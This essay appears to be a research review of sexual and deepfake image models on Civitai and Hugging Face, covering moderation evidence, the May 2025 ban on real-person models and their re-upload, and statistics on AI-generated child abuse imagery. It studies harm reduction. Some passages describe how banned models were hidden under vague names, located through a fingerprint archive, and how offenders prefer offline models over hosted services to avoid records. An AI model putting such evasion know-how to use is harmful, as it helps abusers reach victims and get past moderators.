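Models that make sexual images got more than three times as many downloads as other models. Wei and colleagues group these models with deepfakes as "abusive", although many make lawful pictures. The download numbers show strong demand for sexual content.

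The figures for real people are weak evidence that the community can be trusted. A model of one actress appeals mainly to people interested in her, while anyone can use a model that improves lighting or hands. The rules also banned users from posting sexual pictures of real people, so the count of posted images leaves out the pictures they had most reason to hide. At 582 downloads each, the 13,516 models were still downloaded nearly 8 million times in total, and a single download of a model of somebody's classmate can be enough to cause harm.

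People who shared sexual or deepfake models also tended to have a better position in Civitai's network of followers. Among creators who had shared at least three models, the median follower count of those with three or more of these kinds was 1.5 times that of the rest. For people who shared images, the ratio was six. But people who post a lot are more likely to reach three such posts and are also likely to attract more followers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of posting this content from that of posting a lot.

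According to Wagner and Cetinic, Civitai ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, which gave some uploaders recognition for copying real people. Tips can't have been much of a motive, since all 34,439 celebrity models together had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each.

Wagner and Cetinic analysed the ratings of 40.6 million images posted on the site and found that the NSFW share rose steadily, from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They seem to count everything above the mildest rating as NSFW, including pictures of people in revealing clothes. The rating software also makes mistakes, and they cite research showing that such classifiers wrongly mark images of women as explicit more often than images of men. Even so, a change this large is hard to attribute to errors.

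Wagner and Cetinic suggest a feedback loop in which popular sexual content encourages creators to make more of it, until users regard it as normal. A simpler explanation for much of the rise may be that people who wanted sexual pictures moved to Civitai because hosts such as OpenAI refused their prompts. People who wanted other pictures, such as landscapes, didn't have that reason to move.

Removing models marked NSFW would do little to reverse the trend. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of the NSFW images in their data came from models without that mark, which is a problem for any site that moderates models by their labels.

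### What people pay others to make

Civitai's bounties show what some users wanted but couldn't make or find. A user describes a model or picture, offers a small payment in the site's currency, and chooses a winner from the entries. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% were for LoRA adapters.

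NSFW requests made up 48% of the total, and from September 2024 most requests were sexual. The researchers counted a request as NSFW if its text asked for such content or if Civitai had rated any of its sample images R or higher, which covers partial nudity and adult themes. This test is stricter than the one behind Wagner and Cetinic's 80%. The sums were small, averaging $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for the others, though some users arranged further payments in the comments.

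Only 323 requests were for the likeness of a real person, 289 of them women. Ghosh and colleagues classed 299 as safe for work and 24 as not safe for work, so explicit requests for sexual pictures of real people made up about 0.5% of the market.

That figure is probably too low. The researchers used a language model to find requests for real people, but it would not process very explicit images, so for NSFW requests they gave it only the title and description. It could easily miss a request that included a woman's photograph but not her name. The safe-for-work label is also a poor guide to how an adapter will be used later, since the buyer receives a reusable file.

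Civitai placed a notice on some requests to depict real people, stating that only work-safe images were allowed and explaining how the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the safe-for-work requests but only 58.3% of the NSFW ones, where it mattered more. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 24 requests, 14 of which had the notice, and its 95% range is about 39% to 76%. That whole range is below 85.6%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

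Civitai didn't explain how it decided which requests got the notice. If it relied partly on requesters to say that the person was real, those who wanted sexual images had a reason not to. The 14 NSFW requests with the notice are in some ways more troubling than the 10 without it, because Civitai had marked each as involving a real person and rated a sample image as mature, yet the pages were still up. The sample may not always have shown that person, but the combination should have prompted someone to check.

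In August 2024 Civitai formally banned bounties for real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests persisted and that both kinds were still on the site when they wrote. Their totals combine the months before and after the ban, so it is hard to tell how much the ban reduced new requests. But Civitai didn't remove all the pages its new rule prohibited, although the researchers found only a few hundred in more than 15 months of requests.

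The bounty pages also contain a small example of community moderation. When one user posted a request with pictures of a woman, others questioned its ethics in the comments. The requester replied that the woman was their wife. Nobody could verify this, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it. The commenters had identified the right problem but had no power to act on the reply.

### What people ask of an unguarded Space

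Spaces run on Hugging Face's servers, and people type their requests into a page someone else controls, so researchers can get closer to observing actual use. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, studied Spaces in three steps.

On 25 June 2026 it collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. A language model then read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% contained a check on the finished picture, usually the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photo. This method finds only checks written into a Space's own code. It would miss filters run by an outside service that the Space sends requests to, and it would not show whether the Space's model is bad at drawing nudity.

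AI Forensics tested nine models that powered the most prominent image-editing Spaces. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and one plain request to undress that person. Seven complied. The sample is small, and one attempt per model can't establish how often each would comply. But the researchers used no tricks, so a persistent user would probably have had at least as much success.

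For the third step, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces and spent a week recording what people submitted. The Spaces returned an error message to every user instead of an image. The researchers stored no account details or IP addresses. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages.

| Requests | Share reported | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
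| Sexual, and meant to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual, and aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About one request in 20 was an attempt to make CSAM. In the requests to undress or sexualise someone, 95% of the targets were women. Very few targets were famous, which suggests counts of celebrity models on Civitai leave out a large part of the problem. An abuser using a model that edits photographs needs only a picture of the victim, not an adapter. AI Forensics couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

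A vision-language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand but published no error rate. Mistakes would affect the figure for minors most, since a few misjudged ages would change it noticeably. The number of people behind the requests is also unknown, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count as another request.

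AI Forensics calls 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because it didn't advertise its own as sexual. This seems too confident, since free Spaces probably attract people whom other services have refused. Suppose that only 5% of all image-editing requests are sexual and that all of these end up at free Spaces after being refused elsewhere, while only 1 in 50 harmless requests goes to a free Space because most people are happy with ChatGPT or their phone. Out of 1,000 requests, the Spaces would receive 50 sexual ones and 19 harmless ones, so about 72% would be sexual. AI Forensics could therefore have measured a figure close to 73% even if 95% of all image-editing requests were harmless.

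Despite this result, Mostaque could still be right that most people have good intentions, but that would do little to protect a host without safeguards. If other companies refuse abusive requests, the people who make them will go to hosts that don't. This concentration also makes checking requests on Spaces more worthwhile, because a larger share of the flags would be correct. At a Space where 1 request in 20 targets a minor, if a classifier caught 99% of those requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, about 98% of its flags would be correct.

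Hugging Face received the findings before publication. AI Forensics says it included some of the company's feedback in the report, but it doesn't reproduce the reply or identify the changes. The audit soon prompted questions from politicians. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can generate NCII. It said it had used the prototype to find Spaces on Hugging Face that can do so, and it presents the prototype as proof that automatic detection is feasible.

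Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, so even a test that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones could produce about 15,000 false alarms. The company could start with the popular ones. The audit covered at most 1,400 of these, few enough for a small team to review by hand. Users had also posted comparisons of undressing services on Hugging Face, with scores for quality and cost, and staff could have found those posts with an ordinary search.

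### What the sites removed

The best evidence of successful moderation concerns content depicting children. Hawkins and colleagues cite a Civitai update saying the site had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month. They also found no models designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. They take this as a sign that sites can deal with illegal material by enforcing their rules proactively.

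Civitai reported the numbers itself as part of its voluntary commitments to Thorn, which said in its first progress report that it had not audited what companies told it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such models got through, so the 400 can't be used to calculate a success rate.

According to the first report, from 2024, Civitai at that time removed a model's file after a user reported it and staff confirmed the problem. It then added the file's digital fingerprint to an internal list, which stopped anyone from uploading the same file again. Some of the 400 blocked uploads may have been repeated attempts with a few known models. Blocking those attempts still makes an abusive file harder to find, but the figure doesn't show that Civitai could recognise a new one.

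Civitai told Thorn that it wasn't yet testing new uploads for their ability to produce CSAM because it lacked the automated tools and the hardware. When it banned a model, it also didn't search its collection for other copies. It relied on users to report models, but a report required evidence that the model had produced the forbidden content. Users who suspected a model couldn't lawfully test it, so only someone who had already come across such a picture could supply that evidence. In the first half of 2024, Civitai sent 72 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and it couldn't say how many concerned pictures made on its own service.

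Finding no models for photorealistic minors is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Hawkins and colleagues judged models by their names and descriptions, and they note that people usually share CSAM in more restricted places. Even if their 15,349 models had been a random sample with accurate labels, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 5,000, or around 45 models on a site with 231,000.

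Less direct evidence suggests that Civitai did host models trained on sexualised pictures of minors, at least in drawn form. Training an adapter requires a caption for each picture, and many people use software to write the captions. Wagner and Cetinic extracted these captions from adapter files among the 40,000 most downloaded models. Of the files with readable captions, 5.6% contained terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. The most common captioning tools take their vocabulary from an anime image board, so many of the pictures were probably drawings, and one such caption doesn't reveal what an adapter is for. But these models were popular, and moderators had evidently not found enough reason in their names and sample pictures to remove them. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched more broadly, across eight sharing sites, and found 1,105 listings advertised for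 sexual content involving minors, compared with 935 for likenesses of real people, counting copies and versions separately.

The same captioning software has also been useful for moderation. Haidra, a decentralised network that provides computing power for image generation, used a tagger that could recognise problematic concepts to block abusive pictures on its hardware. This is close to what Mostaque hoped a community would do. It worked because Haidra, like a host, ran the models and could check their output.

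### Why rules on minors held better than rules on consent

Civitai's rules on minors appear to have worked better than its rules on consent, partly because they prohibited more. The site banned photorealistic depictions of minors, so uploading a model built to make them was itself a violation. Civitai did not ban models of real adults until May 2025, so most of the 34,439 celebrity models probably broke no rule and reflect a permissive policy more than lax enforcement.

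Pictures posted on the site are a fairer test of the rule on consent. Wei and colleagues counted 50,843 images on Civitai that users had made with models of actresses. The site had labelled 9.7% of them, or nearly 5,000, as NSFW, although its rules forbade such pictures of real people. Among images made with models of online video streamers, the share was 15.7%. Some of these pictures may not have shown a recognisable person, since users can combine several models, but thousands that Civitai itself had labelled NSFW still warranted review.

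Moderators also face a simpler question about minors. They must judge whether a person looks under 18, which is often difficult, but they don't have to find out whether the person consented. Gorwa and Veale describe another problem that no likeness rule would catch. Some pornographic models on Civitai were trained on pictures scraped from Reddit without permission, including ones that amateurs had posted of themselves. A moderator who looked at the resulting images would have no way of knowing whose body they showed.

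Users complained when Civitai removed models of real people, but hardly anyone will publicly defend a model for making CSAM, so a company that deletes one loses little goodwill and avoids serious legal trouble. It can also use resources developed over decades, such as NCMEC's reporting system and shared lists of known images. Much less support exists for women who discover that someone has made an adapter to generate images of them.

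Moderation probably looks more successful against CSAM models than it is, because researchers can't see many of them. Strangers can find a model of a famous woman only if the listing gives her name or at least a hint, whereas a person who shares a model for CSAM has good reason to disguise it or use a private group. Public counts will therefore include most of the popular celebrity models but few of the worst models involving children. AI Forensics recorded dozens of attempts to sexualise minors within a week at Spaces that nobody had advertised for that purpose, which supports this explanation.

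A loose rule about adults can also leave tools in circulation that could be used to break a strict rule about minors. In 2024 Civitai banned tools advertised as undressing "real people" in "real images". Thorn objected that the same technology works on children however its maker describes it. In January 2025, one of the site's 30 most-downloaded adapters still referred to undressing in its name and had over 360,000 downloads.

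Hawkins and colleagues propose that sites ask for proof of consent before they host a model of a real person. Moderators could then check a document, although people could forge it. The paper also suggests banning users in addition to deleting files, and its figures make this look practical. All the celebrity models on Civitai came from only 2,804 accounts, about half of which had uploaded just one. The other 1,407 accounts had uploaded 96% of the models, and one user had posted 975.

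## Where banned models go

In May 2025, about five months after Hawkins and colleagues counted the celebrity models on Civitai, the site began deleting them. Copies of some soon appeared on Hugging Face. Journalists and researchers tracked both the ban and the copies, so the case is a fair test of what a ban can do once people have the files.

### The payment companies' deadline

Civitai first tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, banning depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the changes to pressure from payment processors. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but it made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them.

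These concessions didn't satisfy the processor. On 19 or 20 May (reports differ), Civitai announced that it was losing card payments. From 23 May, users could not buy the site's currency or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai (2025) complained that some payment companies treat generative AI sites as high-risk, especially if they allow mature content, "even when it's legal and moderated".

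On 22 May, Civitai banned every model and picture of a real person, however innocent. The ban included fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said that the site had to finish the removals that week.

The announcement also cited the European Union's AI Act and the American Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May. The American law prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to set up a process for removing them (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*). Neither requirement would make a site delete harmless fan art, so the payment deadline probably explains the breadth and timing of the ban better than the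 law does. The law may still have made payment companies more cautious.

Civitai has since separated most of its sexual content from its card payments. In August 2025 it launched a filtered, safe-for-work version of the site, which later became a separate service that accepts cards. In April 2026 the safe-for-work site took over the main address and mature content moved to a second domain, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says in *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) that the second site takes only cryptocurrency. If so, card companies have lost much of their leverage over that site. They could force the ban on real people because Civitai needed their services, and a site that doesn't take cards has less reason to comply with their demands.

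From 31 July 2025, Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove the company's core models from its own image generator. Nearly three years after publishing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI could still influence a business that ran its models, but not people who had copies at home.

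### The re-uploads

People who made non-consensual pornography noticed the ban immediately. 404 Media watched a Telegram channel where users urged one another to download models of real people before they disappeared, and others complained that the models were already gone. One prolific creator said the loss really affected them. Volunteers had started an archiving project on Discord earlier in May, but Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than they expected, and one member said "many thousands" could not be backed up.

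By July the project had hundreds of members and a program for uploading models to Hugging Face in batches. Wagner and Cetinic had compiled a list showing that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Starting from that list, 404 Media found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, so roughly one in ten had appeared there within two months.

The surviving tenth may have met much more than a tenth of the demand, since archivists had good reason to save the most popular models first. Other copies could be on private drives or smaller sites. But the archivists' own complaints suggest that many models became hard to get, at least for people who hadn't already downloaded them.

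The uploaders gave the copies names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so a search on Hugging Face for an actress's name wouldn't find them. Users went to a separate archive site, entered the model's old name, address or digital fingerprint, and got a description, sample pictures and a link to the copy. This hid the files much better from the women they depicted, and from moderators who searched by name, than from abusers. Transformer wrote that finding the material "was not difficult".

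Hugging Face was slow to act, but the evidence for how slow is weaker than later accounts suggest. The models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's report. Kamachee and colleagues write that some stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests to remove them. That figure seems to be the age of the one model that Transformer described, not how long Hugging Face had ignored a complaint. That model must have been uploaded around February, before Civitai's ban.

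Some creators moved to Tensor.Art, a sharing site much like Civitai. In July, it also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, citing payment processors and calling the measure temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that creators were running out of easy places to host their models. Moving to Tensor.Art did not free them from payment pressure, because that site also depended on payment processors. Hugging Face has a much broader business, which probably makes it less vulnerable to a card company's objection to one kind of model.

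### A count across eight sites

To study the wider movement of models between sites, Wang and colleagues compared the rules of seven sharing sites, including Civitai and Hugging Face, and listed 17 kinds of content that at least one of them prohibits or restricts. They then searched those sites, and an archive site that publishes no content rules, for 99 keywords based on the list. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check the descriptions of the models they found. It identified 23,947 listings, dating from October 2022 to May 2026, that advertised at least one kind of restricted content.

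Many of these models broke no rule where they were hosted. A listing could have several labels. The most common, for sexualised poses and camera angles, applied to 17,499 listings, and neither Civitai nor Hugging Face prohibits that content. The label for copyright and similar infringements, such as reproducing a cartoon character, applied to 9,065 listings (38%). Only 935 (4%) advertised the likeness of a real person, which all seven sites prohibit or restrict.

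A keyword search can't show how common harmful models are. It deliberately collects models that advertise restricted content, so the proportions describe the search results rather than the sites. It also misses models with uninformative names. The thousands of re-uploads on Hugging Face had such names, which may be why only 621 of the listings came from there. Two experts checked 500 models and found that about 12% of the labels GPT-5 assigned were wrong. It sometimes mistook a warning against misuse for an advertisement for it, and it missed some real people whose names the uploader had disguised.

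Wang and colleagues counted every version and copy separately, which affects their two most striking percentages. The table shows those percentages with their denominators and two figures calculated from the same data.

| Finding | Listings | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from another site | 9,760 | All 23,947 listings | 40.76% |
| Copied from another site, leaving out the archive | 1,442 | 15,629 listings on the other seven sites | 9.2% |
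| Removed from the original site but still available | 997 | 8,318 listings on the archive | 11.99% |
| The same 997 listings | 997 | All 23,947 listings | 4.2% |

The archive consists entirely of copies, so all 8,318 of its listings count as mirrored. Just over half of the remaining 1,442 copies were on one other site that also preserves deleted models. The 40.76% is the share of listings that are copies, not the share of original models that people had copied. If 100 original models had 70 copies between them, 41% of the 170 listings would be copies, whether people had copied 70 originals once each or ten originals seven times each.

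The 997 models are 11.99% of the archive's listings only, although the abstract describes that figure as the share of harmful models still accessible after bans. Neither 11.99% nor the 4.2% is the chance that a banned model remains accessible, because calculating that would require a count of all the models that sites had banned, including those that disappeared completely. For models of real people, 404 Media's 5,000 out of 50,000 is closer to such an estimate, though it covers copies on only one site.

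### The surge of 24 April

More of the listings date from April 2025 than from any other month. The archive held 62% of that month's listings, and 79% of the archive's April listings appeared on 24 April, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. Civitai had 451 new listings that month, so these percentages imply that the archive added at least 577 in one day.

The models were probably copied from Civitai rather than moved, though Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration. The archive is mainly an index of links to files stored elsewhere, and hundreds of entries on a single day look more like a bulk import than hundreds of developers deciding to leave. The models could also have stayed on Civitai, since the April rules did not yet ban likenesses of real people. The timing does suggest that the archivists were reacting to the rules and could do so within a day.

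New listings on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but the comparison is a poor test of the ban on models of real people. The ban came on 22 May, so it could affect only the last third of the month. The researchers also appear to have counted only models that were still on the site when they collected their data, up to a year later. If so, the April figure already excludes the celebrity models that Civitai had deleted. The steady numbers mostly show that people kept publishing sexual models that Civitai still allowed.

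### Where the copies are stored

The archive's operators rely on other companies for storage, mainly Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 2,099 of the archive's listings to 3,820 files there, in 942 repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. A third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each. Two contained the same 9,982 files, just under Hugging Face's limit of 10,000 per folder. The data were collected up to May 2026, so they are better evidence of long-term storage than the disputed five months. However, they cover all kinds of restricted models, and nobody has reported how many of the 5,000 re-uploaded likenesses were still among them.

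About 80% of the repositories had no model card or an empty one, and only 12% carried Hugging Face's adult-content label. Moderation that depends on visitors reading descriptions and reporting what they find will perform badly on such files. But the concentration of files in relatively few accounts makes the archive easier to disrupt. Hugging Face could review 424 accounts by hand in a few days, starting with those that store thousands of files without describing any.

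Wang and colleagues propose that sites share the digital fingerprints of models they remove. Civitai already had fingerprints for the models it deleted, and the archive uses the same ones to help visitors find copies. Hugging Face could automatically compare new uploads with them. This would stop someone from using a batch-upload program to move known files between sites, but it wouldn't catch an altered file or a newly trained adapter. Sites would also have to agree on what to block, since a model that one prohibits may be acceptable on another.

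Some banned or restricted models also return through hosted services. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 matches for such models at two companies that run image models for other developers, including 151 likenesses of real people. One company accounted for all but two of the matches. Such companies can check what their customers make. In 204 attempts to make harmful pictures with six of the models, Stable Diffusion's original filter flagged only 17%, while four newer safeguards flagged 88% to 96%. The test didn't measure false alarms because all the prompts were harmful.

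### Whether removal is futile

The re-uploads seem to support a common objection to moderation, that one company achieves nothing by removing a harmful model if another hosts it. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It has some force for likeness adapters in particular, because anyone with a base model and a couple of dozen pictures could train a new one even if every copy disappeared.

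Kamachee and colleagues reply by appealing to harm reduction, the principle that a measure should be judged by how much harm it prevents overall, even if some people get around it. They defend filtering training data on the same grounds, since an obstacle can stop people with little skill. Keeping abusive tools off mainstream sites also makes them seem less normal. Someone who deliberately evades a safeguard is also a clearer target for the law than someone who uses a tool anybody can find.

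They add that early choices have lasting effects. LAION published its image collection in March 2022, a researcher found child abuse images in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then developers had used the original to train models that are still in common use. The example is a good argument for careful first releases. It also suggests that later removal has limited effect, because cleaning the collection did not change the existing models.

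Their main evidence that imperfect removal works is that legal sales rose after search engines removed links to pirated copies. They also cite a study which found that people shifted towards legal purchases when search engines merely ranked piracy sites lower.

The comparison fits the re-uploads in one respect. Civitai had listed models of real people in a searchable catalogue with sample pictures, but after the ban users had to know about a separate archive. A missing search result creates the same kind of obstacle, though here it is small for people in communities where others share the archive's address.

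The comparison with piracy fits less well in other respects. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, and researchers can count the sale, but there is no lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate. A person who can't find the right adapter may give up, which would be a better result than the piracy studies found, or may use a different tool to do the same harm. Researchers can't tell from sales figures which is more likely.

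The same percentage rise in legal sales can also accompany different percentage falls in piracy. Suppose people buy 100 copies of a film and pirate another 100. If 12 of the pirates buy the film instead, legal sales rise by 12% and piracy falls by 12%. But if people had pirated 400 copies, the same 12 sales would reduce piracy by only 3%. The studies therefore support the claim that obstacles change behaviour, but they don't show how much abuse a ban on models would prevent.

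People can retrain a removed adapter at home, unlike a film that has disappeared, which they can't remake. This weakens the case for removal most when the adapter depicts a private person. An abuser who wants pictures of a former partner probably never expected to find a ready-made adapter of her. Removal should help actresses and streamers more, because strangers could otherwise download adapters of them without collecting pictures or learning to train a model.

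The futility argument is correct only if nearly everyone who loses access to a model finds a copy or a substitute. Suppose the surviving tenth of Civitai's likeness models accounted for 60% of the former demand, and half of the people looking for those models found the archive (both figures are invented). Only 30% of the former use would continue. The ban would have prevented the other 70% if everyone else gave up, but none of it if they all switched to tools that undress a person in an uploaded photo. The number of surviving copies therefore matters less than what people do when they can't find one.

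### Whether total abuse fell

Nobody seems to have published a measurement that answers this. Download counts for the re-uploaded files would help show how many people found them, but the archive's figures are a poor guide. Its listings average 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. Since the archive mostly links to files elsewhere, its figures are probably totals the models accumulated on their original sites before the bans.

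Counts of abusive images after May 2025 have a different problem, because they can include images made without adapters from Civitai. The Grok episode that December produced a large number of sexualised pictures without them, and AI Forensics' Spaces received hundreds of requests that needed only a photo. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, July 2026) reported that researchers were still finding models on Hugging Face that would generate non-consensual deepfakes. Total abuse may well have grown after the ban, but it might have grown more without it. Hotline figures can also rise because detection has improved, since hotlines count the material that people find and report.

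A useful study would need to compare people depicted by models that disappeared after the ban with people depicted by models that survived in the archive. Researchers could identify the deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic's list and check the archive for surviving copies. They could then count new fake sexual images of people in each group, on the sites where abusers post them, for several months before and after the ban. If adapters matter, the numbers should have fallen more for the people whose models disappeared. The researchers would have to match the two groups by fame, because archivists probably saved the models of the most famous women first.

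Even a clear result would apply mainly to celebrities and influencers. For private people, researchers would need to survey a representative sample repeatedly, asking whether anyone has made or shared a fake sexual image of them. Preferably, the surveys would also ask which tool was used, though many victims wouldn't be able to say, and some wouldn't know that the image exists.

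## Preventing sexual images of children

Few people may lawfully look for sexual images of children, so most public knowledge comes from hotlines, the police and the companies that report to them. Most researchers therefore cannot look where abusers post these images to check whether a ban reduced them, as they can with fake sexual images of adults.

Sexual images of children are the hardest case for trust-based release, even though nearly everyone agrees that the material is wrong and users and moderators don't have to argue about consent or taste. Disapproval restrains only people who care what the community thinks, and offenders have communities of their own. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to search for abuse images and assess them. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes an offender who trains and shares adapters on one forum, where other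 members have thanked him over 3,000 times.

A few offenders can do enormous harm because others can reuse what they make. In 2024 the IWF reported that one person had shared models of 128 victims. Anyone who downloads one can make new images at home indefinitely. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told Bloomberg there is "almost no way to have oversight" of a model on a private computer.

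### How the images harm real children

Many AI-generated sexual images of children show a real child, although some people claim that such images have no victim. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained adapters on those photographs and offered the adapters for free, so strangers can share the original images and also generate new ones showing abuse that never happened. Another survivor feared that altered pictures would give the false impression that she had enjoyed the abuse.

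Children who have never been physically abused are also at risk, because offenders can train an adapter on ordinary photographs. Some newer models need only one photograph and no adapter. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum (a site that hides its users' locations). The models included likenesses of known victims, child actors, influencers and young athletes.

A fake can humiliate a child as badly as a real photograph if classmates believe it, and sometimes even if they don't. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of undressing apps, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures. Fakes also make blackmail easier, because the blackmailer doesn't need a real intimate picture. The IWF has heard from girls who were terrified that a blackmailer would send fakes to their parents.

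The harm from pictures of children who don't exist is less obvious. The IWF argues that such pictures strengthen sexual interest in children and make physical abuse more likely. Its main evidence is a 2021 survey by a Finnish charity, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse images had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. But the respondents were users of abuse images who chose to answer, and the survey came before realistic AI images. It also can't separate the effect of the images from the inclinations that led people to them. There is also no good evidence for the opposite claim, that synthetic pictures give offenders a harmless substitute.

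The harm to police work is easier to establish. Investigators with a realistic image have to find out whether it shows a real child who needs rescuing, and time spent investigating synthetic images leaves less time to help real victims. Offenders have also discussed using AI to alter faces and surroundings in photographs of real abuse, which would make the victims harder to find. The IWF adds that defendants may try to dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, although such arguments are still uncommon.

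### What the figures count

Figures for "AI abuse images" may refer to files that analysts found, reports that people submitted, or children who said they were victims. These three counts rise at very different rates.

| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI images and videos that the IWF identified | about 7,000 | 8,029 | no combined figure |
| Videos among them | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
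| Still images among them | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| IWF reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | no figure |
| UK children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | no figure | 397 | 420 |
| US CyberTipline reports involving generative AI | 67,000 | over 1.5 million | no figure |

The first row's 2024 figure is calculated from the 14% increase in 2025 reported in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Since the IWF found only 13 videos in 2024, nearly all of that year's 7,000 or so files must have been still images. Stills therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to 43% of the total. The IWF placed 65% of the 2025 AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

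The number of still images rose sharply again in 2026. BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* gives the IWF's count for January to June as 6,310, 40% more than the 4,512 for all of 2025. (The March report implies 4,586 for that year, and nobody has explained the difference.) If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the total will be nearly three times that of 2025 but less than twice that of 2024. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

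These counts could be far too low. Analysts label a file as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates it, so they count a convincing fake without such a clue as a photograph. They also can't see files on private computers or in encrypted chats. Changes from year to year are hard to interpret because the IWF's totals depend partly on where its analysts look. The IWF searches for material as well as receiving reports, and a single busy forum can supply thousands of files.

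One report can cover many images. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the IWF's total of 491 reports with realistic AI material in 2025, which works out at about 16 files per report. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of every kind that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Analysts therefore recognised AI material in fewer than 1 in 600 reports.

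Reports from children come closer to measuring harm. Under-18s in the UK can use Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says that 420 reports in the first half of 2026 concerned suspected fakes, already more than in all of 2025. Some of these may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software. By the end of June, the IWF had confirmed as CSAM and acted on 268 reports involving suspected fakes, according to ESCB, a local child-safeguarding body.

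Most victims never file a report. A study by UNICEF and two partners, cited by the IWF, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The estimate relies on what children told researchers, and some may not know that a fake of them exists. Even so, it is about 150 times the number of AI files that the IWF identified in 2025.

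The American figures show the sharpest rise and are the hardest to interpret. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* says that NCMEC received over 1.5 million reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. That is a 22-fold rise in a year when the IWF's count of files grew by 14%. Production may have grown enormously in places the IWF can't see, but most of the gap seems more likely to come from changes in who reports and what they report. The reports also cover more than AI-generated CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues point out that the 2024 total includes other exploitation involving generative AI, such as undressing apps and guides to grooming. In 2025, Amazon reportedly filed a very large number of reports about suspected abuse images found while checking AI training data. Those would mostly be old photographs that the company kept away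 from a model rather than AI-generated images.

Nobody knows how many sexual images of children people make with generative models, because a user who runs a published model on their own computer can produce thousands in a night without leaving a record anywhere else.

### Which tools offenders use

The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make AI abuse images. These models run offline and accept any prompt, and offenders can train them on existing abuse images. IWF analysts saw offenders on the dark web warn each other against hosted services because the companies running them might keep records and identify users. Some forums ban members who try to use such services.

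This is good evidence that hosting deters at least some offenders. It doesn't show that hosting reduces the number of images, because the same people recommend open models instead. If no capable open model existed, some offenders would presumably risk using a hosted one, some would go back to photographs and some would give up.

Tangermann reports that Portnoff's estimate of the number of open models people use for CSAM rose from under a dozen to more than 500 in two years. It isn't clear whether the estimate counts base models or adapted versions. The 202 models on a single forum suggest that the number of adapted versions is even higher.

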